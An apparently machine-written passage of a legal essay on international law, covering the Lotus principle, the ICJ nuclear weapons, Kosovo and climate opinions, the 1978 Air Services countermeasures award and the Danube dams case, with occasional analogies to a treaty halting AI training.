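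Both judges read more into the paragraph than it contains. Guillaume treated the Court's inability to reach a conclusion as silence in the law. But the Court had just identified rules that applied, and it attributed its uncertainty partly to the "elements of fact at its disposal". Not knowing whether a small nuclear weapon can spare civilians is a problem of evidence, not a gap in the law. Bedjaoui claimed the Court had said that conduct is not authorised merely because nothing expressly prohibits it. The opinion contains no such statement, and the claim does not fit easily with the finding that weapons need no authorisation. But he was more accurate than Guillaume about the consequences, because a state that used a nuclear weapon to save itself would be taking a legal risk and could not cite the opinion as permission.

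Shahabuddeen thought that the Court had to give an answer. If no rule either prohibited or authorised nuclear weapons, they would be lawful if states may do whatever the law does not prohibit, and unlawful if states need authorisation. The difficulty was choosing between these two principles. He illustrated the danger of the permissive one with a story from Herodotus, in which King Cambyses of Persia asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They found no law that allowed it, but they did find one that let the king do as he pleased.

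Shahabuddeen then suggested several ways to reject a right to use nuclear weapons, most of which accepted the Lotus principle. An act that could wipe out mankind would destroy neutral states too, which self-defence could not justify. The UN Charter also assumes that civilisation will continue, so a court could read it as prohibiting acts that would end civilisation. His most ambitious argument was that states hold their sovereignty alongside one another, as the reference in Lotus to "co-existing independent communities" implies, so a right to annihilate all of them would destroy the framework within which sovereignty exists. On this view, no prohibition is needed because sovereignty never included such a right.

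He was also willing to distinguish Lotus altogether. He observed that the judges of 1927 were dealing with a collision at sea and would hardly have spoken without qualification if they had been thinking about the destruction of the planet. In his view, a state should have to show positive authorisation for acts on that scale. He set the Nicaragua statement aside because it concerned a state's level of armaments, and nobody in that case had questioned the legality of using them.

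This argument resembles Hertogen's reading of Lotus, in which coexistence limits every state's freedom, but it is easier to accept because it covers only catastrophic acts. It depends on the factual premise that the act in question could end civilisation, and the governments defending nuclear weapons denied that this was true of every use. States could disagree in the same way over a new technology, including AI training that one government thinks catastrophic and another thinks routine. A judge could apply the argument once the danger was established, but without a judge each government estimates the danger for itself.

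### Kosovo's declaration of independence

In February 2008 representatives of the people of Kosovo, then under UN administration, declared its independence from Serbia. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". In paragraph 56 of its 2010 opinion, the Court interpreted this as asking only whether the declaration violated international law, so it looked for a prohibition. It said in paragraph 79, in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* quotes, that state practice did not show a new rule against declaring independence. It concluded that the declaration "did not violate international law".

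The Court did not decide whether the people of Kosovo had a right to independence. Many participants had argued about self-determination and "remedial secession", the claimed right of a people to leave a state that gravely mistreats it. The Court interpreted the question in a way that did not require it to resolve those arguments.

In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), Bruno Simma agreed with the result but objected to the Court's method. He argued that the General Assembly had worded its question neutrally, and that a full answer would have considered rules that permit independence as well as rules that prohibit it. In his view, the Court had applied the Lotus principle by moving "straight from the lack of a prohibition to permissibility". He called the principle part of "an old, tired view of international law".

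Simma thought that this method left too few categories. Acts that the law does not prohibit can range from "tolerated" to "permissible" to "desirable", and the law may be deliberately neutral about some of them. An act that is merely tolerated is not illegal, but it is not legally endorsed either. These differences became irrelevant because the Court asked only whether the declaration of independence violated international law. Even a clearly recognised right to declare independence would not have changed its answer.

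Simma's criticism is fair about the Court's choice of question, but the Court did not treat everything unprohibited as a right. It observed in paragraph 56 that an act can violate no rule without exercising a right, and that the General Assembly had asked only about violations. The opinion therefore gave Kosovo no entitlement to statehood. Simma's objection is stronger as a complaint about the opinion's usefulness, because a government told only that an act broke no rule learns little about whether others must accept the act's consequences.

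### How far the Court has relied on Lotus

*Not liking Lotus in Kosovo* (2010), a law blog post, notes that the Court's opinion on Kosovo runs to 44 pages without citing Lotus. Of the individual judges' nine opinions, only Simma's discusses it. This is typical of the Court. Hugh Handeyside's survey of its case law, *The Lotus Principle in ICJ Jurisprudence* (*Michigan Journal of International Law*, volume 29), concluded that the Court had, from its early days, viewed the principle as inapposite at best and an inaccurate statement of international law at worst. *Might contain traces of Lotus* (2023) likewise describes a long period of relative neglect. In the 2002 Arrest Warrant case between Congo and Belgium, three judges went further and described the famous Lotus passage as the high-water mark of an era that had since passed.

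Handeyside's conclusion fits the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion well, since governments pressed the principle on the judges, who put it aside. But the conclusion fits the Court's citations better than its reasoning. The Nicaragua statement assumes that a state is free unless it has accepted a limit. In 1996 the Court said that weapons need no authorisation, and in the 2010 Kosovo opinion, which came after Handeyside's survey, it looked only for a prohibition. The Court's reasons for this approach were specific to each case, namely state practice on weapons in 1996 and the wording of the General Assembly's question in 2010. The Nicaragua statement is broader, but it concerns only armaments. A government therefore cannot safely cite the Court for a general rule that whatever is not prohibited is permitted, although the judges may well begin by asking what prohibits its conduct.

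Other tribunals have been more receptive to the 1927 judgment. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea endorsed it in 2019, in a case between Panama and Italy over the ship *Norstar*, and arbitrators did the same within a year in a dispute between Italy and India over the *Enrica Lexie*. Both cases concerned jurisdiction at sea, so they offer little guidance on dangerous technologies. Serdy (2026), who defends the judgment, separates its rule on jurisdiction after collisions from the wider principle and says that much of the criticism is directed at propositions the majority never endorsed.

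### Climate change and the duty to prevent harm

In the climate case, states had many treaties on the subject, but these left much of their conduct unspecified. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party prepares its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution. The agreement does not assign each state a quantity of greenhouse gases. A state relying on Lotus could have argued that it was free to emit whatever the treaties did not forbid. Some governments did argue that the climate treaties displaced the general rules. Some also said that the customary duty to prevent environmental harm did not fit climate change, because the damage comes from accumulated emissions from all over the world.

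The ICJ rejected both arguments in a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, by the law firm Hausfeld, reports that the treaties work alongside existing international law, and that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm also protects the climate system. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement therefore still has climate obligations.

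The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no damage has occurred yet. The state must then act with due diligence, a standard of conduct that requires a serious effort to prevent the harm but does not require success. It must adopt suitable laws and measures, enforce them, and supervise private companies as well as its own agencies. How much it must do depends on the seriousness of the risk, the available science and the state's resources. For climate change, the Court required a heightened degree of diligence.

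Much of the standard's content comes from scientific evidence. The Court treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, as the "best available science", according to Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025). A government can therefore fail in its duty by ignoring well-established evidence, even if it sincerely disagrees with it. The Court also found that states have a duty to cooperate in good faith, on a sustained and continuous basis.

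The Court applied similar reasoning to the Paris Agreement, holding that the phrase "nationally determined" gives each government only limited discretion over how much it will do. A party must exercise due diligence in preparing its contribution, and the contributions of all parties together must be capable of achieving the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. This is stricter than the WTO panel's reading of "which it considers", which left Russia to judge whether its measures were necessary. Under the Paris Agreement, each state writes its own plan, but its belief that the plan is adequate does not make it so.

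None of this formally contradicts the Lotus judgment. Judges can find a restriction on emissions in a customary duty that states have accepted. That duty is broad enough to cover conduct that no treaty describes, just as humanitarian law covered weapons its drafters had never seen. Even where there is no specific ban, a general rule may already apply.

### Extending the duty to another technology

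A government alarmed by a neighbour's experiments with dangerous viruses could similarly argue that they create a foreseeable risk of serious harm across borders, so the neighbour must take diligent measures to prevent it. It could also rely on Corfu Channel (1949), in which the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of others. That principle also applies outside environmental cases.

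The neighbour could answer that the duty in the 1996 and 2025 opinions concerns the environment. The virus is a fairly easy case, since the Court wrote in 1996 that the environment includes "the very health of human beings". If a computer program crippled foreign banks or hospitals, lawyers would disagree much more about whether the environmental duty applied. Lawyers arguing for a duty would have to rely on the broader principle in Corfu Channel, which the Court has developed in less detail.

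The risk would also be hard to prove. On climate change, the judges could use reports that governments had jointly commissioned and whose summaries they had approved. A new technology may have no such reports, and experts may disagree about a harm that has never occurred. Each government could then choose experts who supported its position, and the judges would have no agreed account of the science to use in assessing its diligence.

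Even an undisputed duty of diligence would not necessarily require a state to stop its AI work. In 1996 the Court did not believe that environmental treaties imposed "obligations of total restraint" during military conflict, and a government could make a similar argument for work it considered vital to its defence. In peacetime, it could point to its licences, inspections and safety tests, while its neighbour insisted that only a halt would be enough. No court could give a binding ruling on the dispute unless both states had accepted its jurisdiction.

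## The Air Services award of 1978

On 3 May 1978, French police turned back an American airliner in Paris. Within a week, the United States began taking steps against French airlines, although no tribunal had yet decided whether France had done anything wrong. Arbitrators later considered whether the United States had been entitled to take them.

### Six flights a week to Paris

The American airline Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) wanted to resume a service from the West Coast of the United States to Paris by way of London. According to the award, published in the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), Pan Am sent its plan to the French civil aviation authority on 20 February 1978. It would fly six times a week in each direction from 1 May. Passengers for Paris would fly to London on a Boeing 747 and continue on a smaller Boeing 727, with the opposite switch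 on the way home. Airlines call this switch a change of gauge. Lori Damrosch writes in *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* (1980) that the case began as "a very small dispute", since Pan Am merely wanted to use its fleet as economically as possible. The airline had no right to carry local passengers between London and Paris, so it would almost certainly have carried fewer people on that leg.

The French authority refused on 14 March. A 1946 agreement between France and the United States allowed changes of gauge in their territory under certain conditions, but did not mention changes in other countries. France concluded that the agreement prohibited a change in London, while the United States concluded that it allowed one. The American embassy asked France to reconsider, and the two governments exchanged arguments without settling the disagreement.

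Pan Am started flying on 1 May anyway. For two days the French police only wrote reports on the flights, which they considered unlawful. On the third day they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without letting passengers off or unloading freight. Pan Am then suspended the service.

On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration, on the understanding that Pan Am could keep flying until the decision. Five days later the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American aviation, ordered Air France and another French airline, UTA, to file their schedules for flights to and from the United States. The order was the first step of a retaliation procedure in Part 213 of the Board's regulations. Damrosch explains that the Board could start this procedure only if it found that the foreign government had denied American airlines their rights. An American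 agency had already made its own finding about France's treaty obligations. France accepted arbitration in principle on 13 May, but it protested the order and warned that more unilateral measures would create a second dispute, over legality and compensation.

The Board's second order, of 31 May, was much more serious. It would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal from 12 July for as long as France kept out Pan Am's service. The United States never implemented it, because the two governments signed a special agreement on 11 July.

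The special agreement put two questions to three arbitrators. Willem Riphagen of the Netherlands presided, the United States had chosen Thomas Ehrlich, and France had chosen Paul Reuter. The first question was whether an American airline had the right to change gauge in London, and the answer would bind both governments. The second was whether the United States had been entitled to act as it did under Part 213. The arbitrators would answer the second question only in an advisory report, "which shall not be binding". The famous passage about each state's legal situation comes from that report.

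Meanwhile, the Board had to cancel its orders, and Pan Am could make 95 flights from London to Paris and 95 back before 10 December, at most six a week in each direction. According to Damrosch, this let the airline operate on exactly half the days between the start of the dispute and the deadline, so that neither side's view prevailed during that period. She adds that Pan Am gained nothing from the arrangement.

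France later complained that the United States had kept the orders in place during the negotiations to extract concessions, including the binding ruling and the interim flights. The United States replied that France had given up nothing it was entitled to. Damrosch had been one of the American deputy agents in the arbitration, so she was not a neutral observer. France accepted arbitration only four days after the first order, which may mean that the pressure worked. But it also accepted less than ten days after the American proposal, which is quick for any government, so it may have been willing to arbitrate anyway.

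### Two readings of a silent treaty

The binding question resembled the one in the Lotus case, and France again argued that the other side needed a permission. France said that states have sovereignty over their airspace, so an agreement that lets in foreign airlines gives them only the rights it expressly states. The United States argued that the agreement restricted changes of gauge only on the territory of the two parties and left airlines free everywhere else.

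The arbitrators called both positions "extreme" and turned to the agreement as a whole. It left most operating decisions to the airlines. It did not mention types of aircraft, for example, and the parties had not needed to amend it when jets arrived. Some changes of gauge in third countries also had to be lawful, since an aircraft can break down abroad and its replacement may be a different size. But the agreement described continuous services from one end of a route to the other and limited their capacity, and an airline could not use a change of aircraft to avoid these terms. By two votes to one, the arbitrators held that an American airline could change gauge in London, provided the service was continuous and did not amount to separate services.

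Reuter dissented because he thought the silence was deliberate. In 1946 the United States had wanted flexibility for its airlines and France had not, and he believed the negotiators had knowingly left the disagreement unresolved. In his view, a tribunal that filled the gap would be legislating for them. He concluded that the general rules of aviation law still applied, including each state's sovereignty over its own airspace, so Pan Am needed French consent. But the agreement obliged the parties to collaborate closely, and he thought this meant France had to negotiate seriously and could refuse only if the change upset the balance of the agreement or seriously endangered legitimate French interests.

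A presumption of freedom would not have helped, because France could claim one for its airspace and the United States could claim one for its airline. The arbitrators had to work out what this agreement was for, and even then they disagreed.

### Each state's legal situation

As a preliminary objection, the United States asked the arbitrators not to answer the second question, on countermeasures, because the order against Air France had never taken effect and had harmed nobody. France replied that it wanted a declaration as redress for the violation of its rights, and that the United States could use Part 213 again. The arbitrators decided unanimously to answer, because both governments had signed an agreement asking them to.

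In the first sentence of paragraph 81 of the award, in the United Nations text, the arbitrators wrote that under present-day international law "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". They made an exception, which many quotations omit, for cases where special obligations under particular treaties produce a different result, especially through the mechanisms of international organisations. Two states can therefore agree by treaty to let someone else decide a question that each would otherwise judge for itself.

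The second sentence allows a state to act on its own judgment. If a situation "in one State's view" results in another state's violation of an obligation, the first state may affirm its rights through countermeasures, within international law's limits on armed force. The arbitrators did not require the state to wait for a tribunal to confirm its view, and they did not say what happens if that view is wrong.

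Leo Gross would have called the first sentence auto-interpretation, though "establishes" sounds more final than anything he thought a single state could do. The arbitrators cited no authority for that sentence or for the one on countermeasures.

The idea behind the award was at least twenty years old. The Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957 concerned a French plan to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees to generate electricity, then return the same quantity to the river before it reached Spanish users. Spain claimed that a nineteenth-century treaty required its consent. The arbitrators, one of whom was Reuter, held that France did not need Spain's consent but had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account. They reasoned that each state has to assess its situation and the applicable rules for itself, reasonably and in good faith, even though another state may reach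 the opposite conclusion. A dispute does not oblige a state to stop what it is doing unless it has agreed to stop, but the state is responsible if it turns out to have exceeded its rights.

Unlike paragraph 81 of the Air Services award, the Lake Lanoux award requires the state's assessment to be reasonable and honest, and it mentions the risk of error. It also concerned a project that France believed to be lawful in itself. A state taking countermeasures, by contrast, knows it is departing from an obligation and needs an excuse, so a tribunal has more reason to check whether the excuse is real.

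### Proportionality and questions of principle

The arbitrators next said that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach". Both governments accepted this rule but disagreed about what to compare. France pointed out that Air France's right to fly to Los Angeles was undisputed, while Pan Am's right to change aircraft in London was the subject of the dispute. It also thought that losing the Los Angeles flights would cost far more than Pan Am had lost. The United States considered the two services roughly equivalent and thought a state could withhold an undisputed right in return for a disputed one.

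The arbitrators considered the importance of the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. The United States had built its aviation policy on many agreements with other countries, so a French ban on changes of gauge in third countries mattered more to it than one route to Paris. In that light, the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". The arbitrators admitted that neither side had supplied enough evidence to decide the point and that their assessment was "very approximative".

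Weighing the questions of principle behind a breach makes proportionality a weak limit, because almost any breach raises one. A government with many similar treaties can always say that it is defending all of them, so the method favours large states with wide interests. Still, ignoring what a breach means for the future would be artificial, since a small violation that goes unanswered can become the accepted reading of a treaty.

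Reuter agreed that principles count, but he wanted the tribunal to consider their probable effects. He thought the real dispute was wider than the two questions in the special agreement, which he called very artificial, and that proportionality depended on the whole dispute. He wrote that one could still "entertain serious doubts" about the proportionality of the American measures, which the tribunal had been unable to assess definitely. He still voted for the answer, so the advisory report was unanimous despite his hesitation about how far the United States had gone.

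The arbitrators also linked proportionality to the purpose of countermeasures, which is to restore equality between the parties and encourage them to keep negotiating. The United States had believed that its airlines could change gauge in third countries, and France had stopped them. By withdrawing a comparable French service, the United States would restore the symmetry of the original positions "in a negative way", since both sides would now lose something. This reasoning was a reasonable account of a bargain over air routes. The arbitrators were less sure what the United States had intended. They wondered whether it had sought simple reciprocity, a quicker settlement or an example to other countries, and doubted that the responsible officials had studied the question very closely.

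### Retaliation while talks or proceedings continue

France argued that a state may take reprisals only when no other legal means are available. The 1946 agreement provided for consultation and, if that failed, for arbitration, so in France's view the United States should have used those procedures first. If the arbitrators had accepted this, a dispute settlement clause would have ruled out countermeasures from the day the parties signed it.

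The arbitrators found it "tempting" to say that states in negotiations have a general duty not to aggravate their dispute, but concluded that neither general international law nor the 1946 agreement prohibited countermeasures during talks. They recognised that a countermeasure can provoke another and make the conflict worse, and had already described the events of May as an escalation. They therefore called for great moderation and a genuine effort to settle, and wrote that a countermeasure should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". The United States had offered a faster procedure along with its threat, which counted in its favour.

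Arbitration was a harder issue because many jurists believed that it ruled out countermeasures. Damrosch cites a 1934 resolution of the Institute of International Law, a learned society, that prohibited reprisals where judges or arbitrators had compulsory jurisdiction and could order provisional measures, unless the other state tried to evade or delay the proceedings. The United States answered that no tribunals were yet ready to order immediate protection. Without pressure, a state that benefited from delay would have no incentive to cooperate.

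The arbitrators largely accepted the American argument, but they made the right to take countermeasures shrink as a tribunal became able to do the same job:

1. Before the case reaches a tribunal, the right remains. This is true even if the parties have agreed in principle to arbitrate, because they may still have to negotiate a special agreement. A state that takes countermeasures in this period must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration.
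2. Once a tribunal is in a position to act and can order interim measures, the right to start countermeasures disappears, to the extent that the tribunal can achieve what they were meant to achieve. The tribunal may also end those already in force.
3. If the tribunal's power to order interim measures is narrow, part of the right may survive.

The arbitrators added that countermeasures are no longer justified if the proceedings belong to an institution that gives some assurance of enforcement. A promise to arbitrate does not by itself remove the justification.

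The United States had acted entirely in the first period. It had offered arbitration the day after the incident at Orly, and the special agreement that created the tribunal also cancelled the Board's orders. The arbitrators unanimously concluded that the United States had been entitled to act as it did. They conceded that allowing countermeasures between states that had already agreed to arbitrate might be regrettable. But they thought states would accept arbitration clauses more readily if they did not lose the right to take countermeasures as soon as they signed.

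That argument is plausible, though accepting it would reward a government for keeping its arbitration clauses vague, since every detail left for later negotiation prolongs the period in which it can retaliate. Damrosch notes that in 1980 two judges of the International Court of Justice, Morozov and Tarazi, objected to the United States taking countermeasures against Iran while its case over the seizure of its embassy in Tehran was before the Court.

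### The conditions of 2001

In 2001 the International Law Commission finished its articles on state responsibility, which set out general rules on the consequences of breaking an international obligation. The articles are not a treaty. Articles 49 to 54 govern countermeasures. In its draft commentary, the Commission (2001) describes countermeasures as a feature of a decentralised system and as open to abuse because states are so unequal in power.

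Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act, and only to induce it to stop and make reparation. Countermeasures may not be used to punish, so an order meant as a warning to third countries would be hard to defend. The injured state may temporarily suspend its own obligations, but must do so, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume them later. Article 50 excludes the use of force, violations of fundamental human rights and breaches of other rules that states cannot set aside. It also requires the state to respect the inviolability of diplomats and to follow any dispute settlement procedure in force with the other side. Article 51 requires the response to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question.

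Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the other to comply, then announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights. It must suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions, unless the other state obstructs the proceedings in bad faith. Under Article 53, the countermeasures must end once the other state has complied. Article 54 leaves open whether states that are not themselves injured may respond to a breach of an obligation owed to a wider group. The Commission called such cases controversial and the practice embryonic.

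The 1978 award is stricter than these rules on one point. Under Article 52, a state may continue its countermeasures while a tribunal that can issue binding decisions considers the case, if the wrongful act is also continuing. Under the award, a state could not start new countermeasures once the tribunal had the power to order, or even recommend, adequate interim measures.

The Commission also declined to limit a state to suspending the same obligation that the other had broken. Under such a limit, a state could not respond to human rights abuses, for example, because it cannot answer them by abusing people itself. The Commission observed, however, that a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate, and cited Air Services as an example. Responding in the same field would work poorly for a halt obligation. If one state secretly trained a prohibited AI system and another resumed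 training in reply, the two would be equal again, but the danger that had led them to sign the agreement would have grown.

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. It therefore differs from suspending or ending the treaty for material breach, meaning a violation serious enough under the law of treaties to justify that step. France and the United States had argued about both. According to the casebook notes in *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the arbitrators neither referred to the law of treaties on this point nor asked whether the alleged breach was material, which implies that a state can take countermeasures even against a minor breach. Damrosch similarly argued that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was not intended to cover responses to non-material breaches. The distinction affects how quickly a state can act. A party that wants to suspend a treaty under the Convention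 must normally notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board issued its first order six days after the incident at Orly.

### A mistaken belief in a breach

The International Law Commission rejected one possible reading of paragraph 81, that a state's own opinion is enough to justify a countermeasure. Its commentary explains that Article 49 sets an objective standard, so there must actually have been a wrongful act. A state that relies on its own assessment "does so at its own risk" and may be responsible for its own wrongful conduct if the assessment is incorrect. If a government bound by a halt agreement resumed AI training because it sincerely but mistakenly believed that a rival had done so, it would be in breach.

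In a footnote on the Air Services award, the Commission denied that the United States would have been justified even if France had not broken the agreement. According to the footnote, the arbitrators went on to hold that the United States was actually responding to a French breach, and they did not decide that an unjustified belief that France had breached the agreement would have been enough.

Paragraph 74 of the award complicates this reply. In it, the arbitrators thought it "quite obvious" that they had to consider the lawfulness of the American action regardless of whether France had violated the agreement. Read alone, that sentence makes a countermeasure's legality independent of any breach. The arbitrators' vocabulary is consistent with that reading. Damrosch collected several places where they wrote of an "alleged" breach or violation, in addition to the phrase "in one State's view".

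The next sentence of paragraph 74 is more favourable to the Commission. The arbitrators assumed, for the sake of argument, that France's earlier violation had later been established in a way that bound France. They asked whether the American response might still have violated the United States' obligations, perhaps because it was too severe or came too soon. They did not consider the case in which France was right and the United States had made an honest mistake, and the United States had not asked them to. It argued that reprisals require a prior breach and that France had committed one at Orly, whether or not a tribunal had confirmed it.

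The Commission was therefore right that the award does not excuse a mistaken belief, but it went too far in saying that the arbitrators had found an actual breach. On the binding question, they stated that nobody had asked them whether any fact or situation constituted a breach, and their answer in favour of American airlines applied only to a continuous service. They could easily have concluded from that answer that France had wrongly turned back Pan Am's aircraft, but they did not. Reuter's position is even harder to reconcile with the Commission's account, because he believed that Pan Am needed French consent yet agreed that the United States was entitled to respond. He did not explain why in his opinion, but he may have been accepting the assumption in paragraph 74, or he may have thought that France had failed in its duty to negotiate.

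The own-risk rule has better support elsewhere. At a 1930 conference in The Hague on codifying international law, every state that answered the question considered a prior wrongful act indispensable for reprisals, and the International Court of Justice has since required one in the case about dams on the Danube. There is also a strong reason for the rule. If sincere belief were enough, a state could lawfully retaliate against an innocent neighbour, the neighbour, sincerely believing the retaliation illegal, could lawfully retaliate in turn, and neither would owe the other anything. Under the Commission's rule, a state that retaliates when there was no prior breach is in the wrong from the start, even if nobody yet knows it.

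The risk deters a government less when no one is likely to rule on the dispute. The Commission acknowledged that its articles could not create compulsory dispute settlement and left that to states. A powerful government that has accepted no court's jurisdiction may retaliate on doubtful legal grounds and never face legal consequences.

### Provisional retaliation

Damrosch discussed a 1935 Harvard draft convention on treaties that would have let a party suspend its obligations provisionally while it sought a ruling from a competent tribunal. The suspension would be definitively justified only if the tribunal ruled that it was. Damrosch also described a variant in which a tribunal would find retaliation without a prior breach unjustified, but would consider the retaliating state's good faith when deciding whether it owed reparation. Both arrangements would work only where a tribunal had jurisdiction.

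Damrosch also mentioned an aviation dispute of 1974 and 1975 in which the United States adopted a new interpretation of a standard clause as its basis for retaliating against the Netherlands. The risk of error was considerable, because arbitrators might well have rejected that interpretation. The notes in *Air Services Agreement Case* report that many members of the International Law Commission from developing countries later had similar worries. They feared that a right to take countermeasures would let powerful states put economic and political pressure on weaker ones, with no real prospect of the reverse. Their concern was reasonable, since a small country with no airline flying to Los Angeles could hardly have done to the United States what the United States threatened to do to France.

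In 1979 Congress enacted a power modelled on Part 213 and allowed the Civil Aeronautics Board to retaliate without a hearing, subject to the President's approval. A Senate committee called such a power a "persuasive deterrent" against foreign restrictions and cited the award as upholding proportional countermeasures against a government that violates an aviation agreement. In the passage Damrosch quotes, the committee did not mention that this part of the award was only advisory.

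## The Danube dams case: acting on one's own view and being judged later

The Air Services arbitrators gave only an advisory answer about retaliation, and the United States had never carried out its main threat. Hungary and Czechoslovakia went further in their dispute over dams on the Danube. Each acted on its own reading of the law, and the International Court of Justice later found both partly wrong. The facts come from its judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), which both sides had promised in advance to accept as binding.

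### The joint project of 1977

In September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, then both communist, signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. A dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would send most of the river into a canal on the Czechoslovak side, which would feed a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. Further downstream, Hungary would build a smaller dam and power station at Nagymaros. The two states would share the costs, the electricity and the ownership of the main works equally. The treaty described the system as "single and indivisible", and neither country could run it as planned without the other.

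Delegates of the two governments were to settle disputes. If they could not agree, the governments had to decide. The treaty gave no role to a court or arbitrator.

Work on the dams began in 1978. As late as February 1989, Hungary agreed to speed it up. By that spring the dams at Dunakiliti and Gabčíkovo were 90 and 85 per cent complete, but at Nagymaros little existed beyond dykes and a temporary dam to protect the building site. The project had become very unpopular in Hungary. On 13 May 1989 the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros. In July it stopped preparations to close the riverbed at Dunakiliti, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros.

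Hungary worried most about the plan to run Gabčíkovo in "peak mode", storing water and releasing it when demand for electricity was highest. It feared that the old riverbed would be left with very little water, that groundwater would fall across the surrounding plain and that wildlife would die out. It also expected damage to the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk unacceptable but admitted nobody could be certain the harm would occur.

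### Hungary's plea of necessity

Hungary did not argue that the treaty allowed it to stop. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". Necessity excuses a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect something vital. The International Court of Justice accepted that customary law recognises this excuse, but only in exceptional cases. Using a draft by the International Law Commission, the Court identified five conditions relevant to the case, all of which Hungary had to meet:

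1. It was protecting an essential interest.
2. A grave and imminent peril threatened that interest.
3. Breaking the obligation was the only means of protecting it.
4. The breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state.
5. Hungary had not contributed to the situation itself.

The Commission's draft also ruled out the plea where the treaty excludes it, explicitly or implicitly. The drafters of a halt obligation for AI training could therefore exclude the plea in advance.

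The Court agreed with the Commission that the state concerned is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions, so Hungary's own alarm, however sincere, was not enough. The Court accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but found that Hungary had not proved a grave and imminent peril.

Hungary had to show that the danger was real in 1989, and the Court held that "mere apprehension" was not enough. Hungary did not have to show that damage had already occurred, because a peril is a risk. Imminence usually means that the danger is close in time, but the Court allowed that a distant danger could also qualify if the evidence at the time established that it was certain and inevitable. Hungary had difficulty meeting this test because the harm it feared was both distant and uncertain.

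At Nagymaros, the danger from the reservoir depended on how much the operators used peak mode, and the two states had not yet settled the final operating rules. The threat to Budapest's wells looked more urgent, but dredging for building materials had already deepened that part of the riverbed before 1980. At Gabčíkovo, Hungary feared slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. The Academy reported that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction. Hungary's requests for more research were scientifically responsible, but they showed that it had not yet established the danger.

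Hungary also had other options. It could have added gravel to the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current carried away, treated river water for Budapest's drinking supply, or used its own dam at Dunakiliti to regulate the flow. Some of these measures would have cost more, but the Court did not accept the extra cost as a reason to break the treaty.

Finally, the Court held that Hungary had helped bring about any state of necessity that might have existed. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then stopped work three months later. This part of the reasoning is less persuasive. Hungary's changes of mind made it an unreliable partner, but the Court did not explain how they had created an ecological danger.

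The Court rejected Hungary's plea because Hungary had not proved a peril. It did not decide whose scientists were right, and it did not need to find that the dams were safe. Fourteen judges voted against Hungary on the suspension of work, and only the Hungarian judge, Géza Herczegh, voted in its favour.

This test is hard to meet when a danger is severe but uncertain. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster cannot meet it, and by the time the evidence improves it may be too late to act. Later in the same judgment, the Court called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible, but it applied that advice to the future operation of the dams, not to Hungary's decision in 1989. A looser test, however, would let any sufficiently worried government escape a treaty. If a state withheld advanced chips that it had promised a rival by treaty, because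 it feared what the rival's next AI system might do, it would face the same problem of proof as Hungary.

Even a successful plea of necessity would not have released Hungary from the treaty. Necessity excuses a state from responsibility only while the emergency lasts, and the duty to perform revives afterwards. Hungary conceded that it would still have had to compensate Czechoslovakia.

### Czechoslovakia diverts the Danube

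Czechoslovakia repeatedly demanded that Hungary resume work. In October 1989 it warned that it would otherwise build a substitute on its own territory. A Bratislava engineering firm later outlined seven alternatives, and only one, known as Variant C, did not need Hungary's agreement. It involved a new dam at Čunovo, where Czechoslovakia owned both banks, about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti.

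Construction began in November 1991. In late October 1992, workers closed the riverbed with stones and concrete and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water into the canal.

The Court treated the construction and the diversion as separate acts. It held that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build, because the works stood on its own territory and it could still have abandoned them if the two governments had reached an agreement. Preparing to commit a wrongful act is not the same as committing it. If a halt agreement prohibited only training runs, a state could similarly build the data centre for a prohibited run without breaking the agreement.

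Operating Variant C was a breach. Czechoslovakia argued that Hungary had agreed in 1977 to a diversion of the river. The Court answered that Hungary had agreed only as part of a joint operation with shared benefits. Variant C looked much like the original project, but Czechoslovakia alone controlled it and took most of the water for its own use.

The judges voted nine to six that Czechoslovakia could build its diversion works, and ten to five that it could not operate them. The published votes show that only four of the fifteen judges took both positions. Six voted against Czechoslovakia on both questions, and five voted for it on both. The distinction between preparing a breach and committing one is sensible, but few of the judges supported deciding this case that way.

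Slovakia, which became independent in January 1993 and took over Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute, offered three justifications. It first argued that when one party makes a treaty impossible to carry out literally, the other may apply it as closely as possible. The Court did not decide whether such a principle exists, because the principle could not justify going outside the treaty even if it did. Slovakia also claimed a duty to limit its losses. The Court replied that failing to do so might reduce the compensation a state can claim, but that the duty could not make an unlawful act lawful.

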